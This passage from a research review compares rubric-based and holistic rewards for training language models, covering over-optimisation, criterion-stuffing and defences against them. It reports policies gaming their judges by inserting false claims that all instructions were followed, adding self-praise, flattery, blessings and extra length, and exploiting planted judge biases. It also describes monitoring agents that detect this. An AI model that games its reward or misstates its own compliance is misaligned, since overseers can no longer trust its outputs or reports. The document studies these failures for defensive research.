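Adding the broad item to the sum helped almost as much as grouping the existing criteria. The gains from the two kinds of change largely added up, since the best results came from both replacing the sum and including the broad item. Coverage didn't fall for the item sum or for ProRubric.

Tests on edited answers, run before any training, suggest how the broad item worked. When the reward included it, naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 3.0 points out of 100 instead of 7.3. Adding a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 4.6 points, but did not lower it when the broad item was left out.

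This result is encouraging for adding a holistic item, but the test was unusually favourable. The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria for appropriateness, so the policy was in effect training for the test, which is why the experimenters don't count the item as part of ProRubric. The item is also narrower than an overall-quality mark, and the judge answers it only with yes or no.

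The judge wasn't very good at applying the item either. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and when DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of those verdicts, it rated about half of them unwarranted. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The item therefore discouraged additions much more than omissions, and a designer who wants to catch missing advice still needs a specific criterion for it.

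### A reward model alongside the checklist

Xia and colleagues tested a more general holistic signal, but only for chat. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on rubrics, on a reward model's scores, and on combinations of the two. When the reward was the sum of the rubric items, the rubric score kept rising while the win rate on Arena-Hard peaked and then fell. Criteria about conciseness made up about a third of the weight in the communication-style group, but the policy met fewer of them as training went on because the other criteria outweighed them.

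The table gives each policy's best Arena-Hard score at any checkpoint and its average score over steps 400 to 600, when this kind of decline usually appears.

| Training reward | Average, steps 400–600 | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Item sum | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| Reward model alone | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Item sum plus reward model | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Standardised item groups plus reward model | 78.1 | 79.0 |
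| Items plus the part of the reward model's score they don't predict | 79.6 | 81.2 |

Adding the reward model to the item sum raised the later average by 10.7 points, while adding the items to the reward model raised it by only 1.0. On these figures, most of the improvement came from the holistic part, although the last row suggests that the items help more when the two signals don't count the same qualities twice.

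In the plain sum, the reward model may also have had more influence than the item score despite their equal weights, because its scores have no fixed range, whereas the item score lies between 0 and 1. But the run with standardised groups gave almost the same result with the reward model as only one of three to six components, so a modest share for the holistic signal was apparently enough.

Arena-Hard is itself holistic, since its judge compares complete responses. This favors the reward model, which was trained to predict preferences between complete responses. The 9.7-point lead over the item sum shows that a holistic reward is better at raising a holistic score, but not that the trained policy stopped stuffing its answers. Xia and colleagues report response lengths only for item-based training, so readers can't check whether the policies trained with the reward model wrote less. A test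 on separate expert criteria, like the physicians' criteria in the medical experiment, would be more informative. Without repeated runs, readers also can't tell how much of the differences of about a point is due to chance.

### Remedies without a holistic part

Xia and colleagues also tested two methods that keep the reward entirely item-based. One is Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026. It ignores a random share of the criteria, here 30% or 50%, each time it computes a reward, so that the policy can't rely on any particular one. The other is their own method of standardising groups of items. These are the average scores over steps 400 to 600:

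| Benchmark | Item sum | Dropout, 30% | Dropout, 50% | Standardised groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks and needs neither a second judge nor new criteria. But it may not remove the incentive to stuff, because meeting another item still raises the expected score by as much as before. With 20 equal items, a letter that meets 18 of them still has an expected score of 0.90 when a random half is used, and the short note still has 0.40. Dropout does make the reward noisier, and it may keep the policy from exploiting one criterion that the judge credits too easily.

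On Arena-Hard, dropout gained at most 2.1 points over the item sum, compared with 10.7 for adding the reward model. That comparison favours the reward model for the reason already given, and none of these experiments directly compared the two methods on a benchmark made of expert criteria.

Standardising the groups stops those with the most criteria from dominating the reward, so conciseness gets more influence if it belongs to a small group. At step 600, responses were about 13% shorter with standardised groups than with the item sum. But average length still grew between steps 400 and 600, by about 37% with standardised groups and 38% with the item sum.

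A developer can also strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty kept the item-sum policy's appropriateness at 49.3, but mostly by preventing it from learning, since coverage reached only 28.4. A weaker penalty worked much better when the aggregation method was changed to ProRubric, which reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. With the same weaker penalty, the item sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. Stopping early would have helped less, because appropriateness under the item sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

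The version of Qwen3-4B with the best appropriateness score in that study, 66.3, was never trained on a rubric reward. It was fine-tuned to imitate ready-made responses, each chosen with a rubric as the best of six attempts. Its HealthBench score, 35.1, was about the same as ProRubric's. The responses may have come from a better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But choosing the best of six limits how much a rubric can influence a response, because a stuffed answer can be chosen only if one of the six happens to be stuffed. Imitation also lowered the larger model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points, whereas training on the item sum raised it by about 7.

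## Can a model learn to game the holistic judgment as well?

An overall mark is also a proxy for quality, so a policy can learn to raise it without writing better responses. This may be harder to notice than criterion-stuffing. When the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained began adding disclaimers, the item verdicts showed which criteria rewarded the disclaimers. But if the average overall mark for condolence notes rises from 6 to 8, you can't tell from the log whether the notes became warmer or just longer.

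### How over-optimisation works

The classic study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used reward models. These are holistic judges because they give a whole response one number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

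As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance $d$ between the policy and the starting model is the square root of their KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the gain is back to zero, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

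Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The fall in quality suggests that the policy has learned to produce kinds of response that the proxy consistently overrates. Random errors in the proxy would not explain it. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, some responses would score high by luck, and the real gain would be smaller than it looked. But under ordinary assumptions about the noise, quality would still rise with the score.

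*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted those policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the distance a policy may move and the amount of preference data as separate limits, because the earlier work had no clear formula for the effect of more data.

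### Tricks that policies find

In an early experiment reported in *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving it a high reward. The judge was checking individual rubric items, but the claim isn't about any particular item, so it could probably sway an overall score too.

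Other teams have reported policies that learned to write longer responses, praise themselves or flatter the user. These reports rarely show which bias in the judge caused the behaviour, because a real judge has many biases and nobody knows the responses' true quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical or instruction-following prompts with a bias in favour of particular words, blessings, self-praise or a rigid format. An ordinary judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the score if the response had the favoured feature.

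The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps.

| Planted bias | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
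| Rigid format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally found a bias sooner if the favored feature already correlated with good responses. A blessing such as "May his memory bring you peace" is common in condolence notes, so a policy writing them would probably discover a judge's bias toward blessings quickly. Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited that bias rapidly. The exception was the rigid format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

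The gaming hurt the models' performance. From a starting HealthBench score of 42.8, medical training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On instruction-following prompts, the self-praise bonus lowered the score on IFBench, a test that programs can check, from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, the same policy scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and the 8.5 of a policy trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the tricks also worked on Arena-Hard's judge.

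These experiments show how a policy responds to a bias in its judge, but not how strong such biases are in real holistic judges. They also didn't test a confident tone, which could mislead a judge in a similar way. A designer can test for a suspected bias before training, for example by adding the same self-praising sentence to 100 condolence notes and checking whether their overall marks rise.

The risk of gaming may be greatest when the policy also judges its own responses, because anything that improves its writing style may also change what it rates highly. Developers can keep training such a judge on tasks with checkable answers and give it rules against known tricks, but getting better at checking mathematics won't necessarily improve its ability to recognise false warmth.

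### Penalties for known tricks

He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires that the response contain no odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the second that it be complete, with no cut-off final sentence. They say this fully solved the problem in their experiments. Without the two criteria, the policy tended to produce false claims or overlong responses. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison with examples, so it doesn't show how often the tricks occurred before or after the change.

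The penalty was also unusually strong. He and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single self-congratulating sentence reduced the reward to 0. In a weighted sum of 20 equal items, the same sentence would lower the item score by only 0.05. At $\alpha=1$, adding it would still increase the total reward if it raised the overall mark by more than half a point out of ten. But the all-or-nothing rule doesn't penalize self-praise in a response that has already failed another criterion, because the reward is already 0.

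Someone has to notice a trick before writing a criterion against it. Two methods use a language model to look for faults in actual responses. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the model compares two responses, looks for signs that either is exploiting the rubric, and turns what it finds into new criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) divides an answer into small units and has the model examine those that earned no credit for required content. For each undesirable property it finds, the model writes a prohibition beginning "A unit should not". For a condolence note, one might be "A unit should not comment on the quality of the note." The prohibitions cannot concern required content, so they don't duplicate the criteria that reward it.

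Length is easier to penalise because a program can count words. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each extra word, but the right amount depends on the prompt. A penalty that keeps condolence notes short could make answers to tax questions incomplete. A separate word limit for each type of task is less crude, but responses can still grow up to the limit.

Correcting for length also leaves a judge's other biases in place. If a judge gives higher scores to both long and flattering answers, a policy that can no longer gain from length can still gain from flattery. The 2024 study of direct training found that a length correction changed the balance between win rate and distance from the starting model, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The study used one kind of correction in one kind of training, so others may work better.

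### Does a trick have to fool both scores?

Supporters of hybrids can argue that gaming both scores should be harder than gaming one, because the two fail in different ways. A letter stuffed with material to satisfy the checklist items loses points with a holistic judge. Adding a sentence of self-praise may raise the holistic score, but it meets no items.

When the reward is a sum, however, the model doesn't need to game both the items and the overall judgment. At $\alpha=1$, note A's reward is 0.70 and note B's is 0.80. If self-praise raises A's overall mark from 4 to 6, A's reward also becomes 0.80, even though its item verdicts haven't changed. The items would stop this only if the trick lowered their part of the reward by at least as much as it raised the overall part. A stock blessing might lower it that much, because it breaks the rule against stock phrases.

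Taking the lower of the two scores would fit the argument better. A would then get its overall score of 0.4 and B its item score of 0.7. Adding the self-praise would raise A to only 0.6, so it would still lose, and meeting more items wouldn't help it. But improving the higher score wouldn't increase the reward, so training might be slower. None of these experiments tested this rule.

A sum does help when errors are random and independent. Suppose the overall mark and the item score measure the same quality, each with an error as variable as the quality itself. If a response scores 2 points above average on one of them, its expected true advantage is only 1 point, because half of the apparent advantage is error. If its average on both scores is 2 points above the norm, the expected true advantage depends on how far the errors agree:

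| Correlation between the two errors | Expected true advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

This calculation uses the noise model that Gao and colleagues describe, with normally distributed errors. It does not account for a policy that searches for the errors the two scores share.

The two scores are more likely to share errors when one model supplies both, as in the reward that Weng and colleagues use. If that model mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, it may pass a response on the accuracy item and also give it a higher overall score. Weng and colleagues say their reward has no way to resolve severe disagreement between its parts. A designer could have people read the responses whose two scores differ most, but this check would miss a trick that raises both scores.

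Two different models can also share a bias, most likely toward longer responses. Longer responses tend to meet more checklist items, and if the holistic judge also scores them higher, an extra paragraph might add 0.05 to the item score and 0.02 to the holistic score. The holistic score then increases the incentive for length that it was supposed to reduce.

Weng and colleagues' results show that these weaknesses don't always ruin training. After about 800 steps with the full hybrid reward, all four policies had improved by 2.1 to 12.1 points on IFEval and IFBench. Programs check the answers on these tests, so flattery can't raise the scores. But the reward also included code checks, which train the same skill, so the gains don't show whether the policies were gaming the overall mark in their other writing.

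### Lowering the weight during training

If a policy needs time to find a holistic judge's weaknesses, lowering the weight of the overall mark during training could limit how much the policy gains from exploiting them. Weng and colleagues' schedule, which lowers this weight, $\alpha$, to 0 by step 800, would have this effect, although they chose it because they expect the mark to be most useful early in training.

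The schedule would defend better against some tricks than others. If a policy discovered tricks at the same steps as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, it would find self-praise at step 478. By then $\alpha$ would have fallen to 0.40, and the overall mark would make up 29% of the written weight on a prompt without code checks. But the policy would find blessings at step 68, when $\alpha$ would still be 0.92, and would have hundreds of steps to learn that trick before the reward for it disappeared.

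Lowering the weight of the holistic score also weakens its check on criterion-stuffing. Before lowering that weight, a designer would therefore need evidence that her policy is gaming the holistic score more than the checklist items. Weng and colleagues' results don't provide that evidence.

### A judge kept out of training

A developer can train a policy with rewards from one judge and use a second judge only to decide when to stop training. The policy then gets no rewards from the second judge that could teach it that judge's weaknesses.

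*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what a judge not used in training could detect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's responses on a separate benchmark. In medicine, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by more than 21 points by step 600. A constant difference in strictness would make Claude's scores lower throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

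Claude's scores also allow a rough comparison between stopping early and dropping half of the criteria at random:

| Training reward | Medicine: best checkpoint | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best checkpoint | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item sum | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Item sum, about 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given a score 10 points higher than dropout's later average. The best checkpoint's score is slightly inflated, because the highest of about 30 readings is partly due to luck. A developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

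Yang and colleagues used Claude to measure the decline, not to stop the runs, and Claude graded with the benchmarks' rubrics. A judge that works through a list may still approve a stuffed response. The reversal found by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that a rubric-free judge is better suited to catching stuffing. Yang and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model family, because Claude was a stronger model too.

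The extra cost can be modest. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. If the training judge scores 1,000 responses per step and Claude grades 200 responses every 20 steps, the training judge scores 20,000 responses between checks. Claude's grading would then add about 20% to the grading bill, assuming both judges read and write similar amounts.

Stopping early can't produce a better policy than training has already reached. If quality falls from the start, the best checkpoint is the model before training. The evaluation judge also becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose between rewards, prompts or training runs. After 50 such choices, the selected set-up may be the one that best fits that judge's biases. If the evaluation judge shares a bias with the training judge, its score may stay steady while the policy exploits that bias, as Arena-Hard's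 score did for one self-praising policy.

Reading the responses is a useful second check. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares responses from early and late in training, looks for a habit that has spread, and then searches for when it began. The agent had access to the rubrics and total scores, but not to the planted bonus. The best version detected the gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step fell inside or close to the reference ranges. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run contained only one planted bias, so ordinary training would be harder to diagnose. But the agent's report can identify the trick, which a falling score can't, so the developer can write a criterion against it.

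A holistic judge can also help before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a bad response that still meets every rubric item, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. A separate quality judge confirms that the fault is serious, and the system then revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was 72.8% when the researchers kept the example responses but didn't ask for ones that exploit the rubric. The policy never receives a reward from the quality judge, so it can't learn to exploit that judge. But the same model wrote the bad responses, judged them and repaired the rubrics, so the process may miss any fault that this model doesn't recognise.
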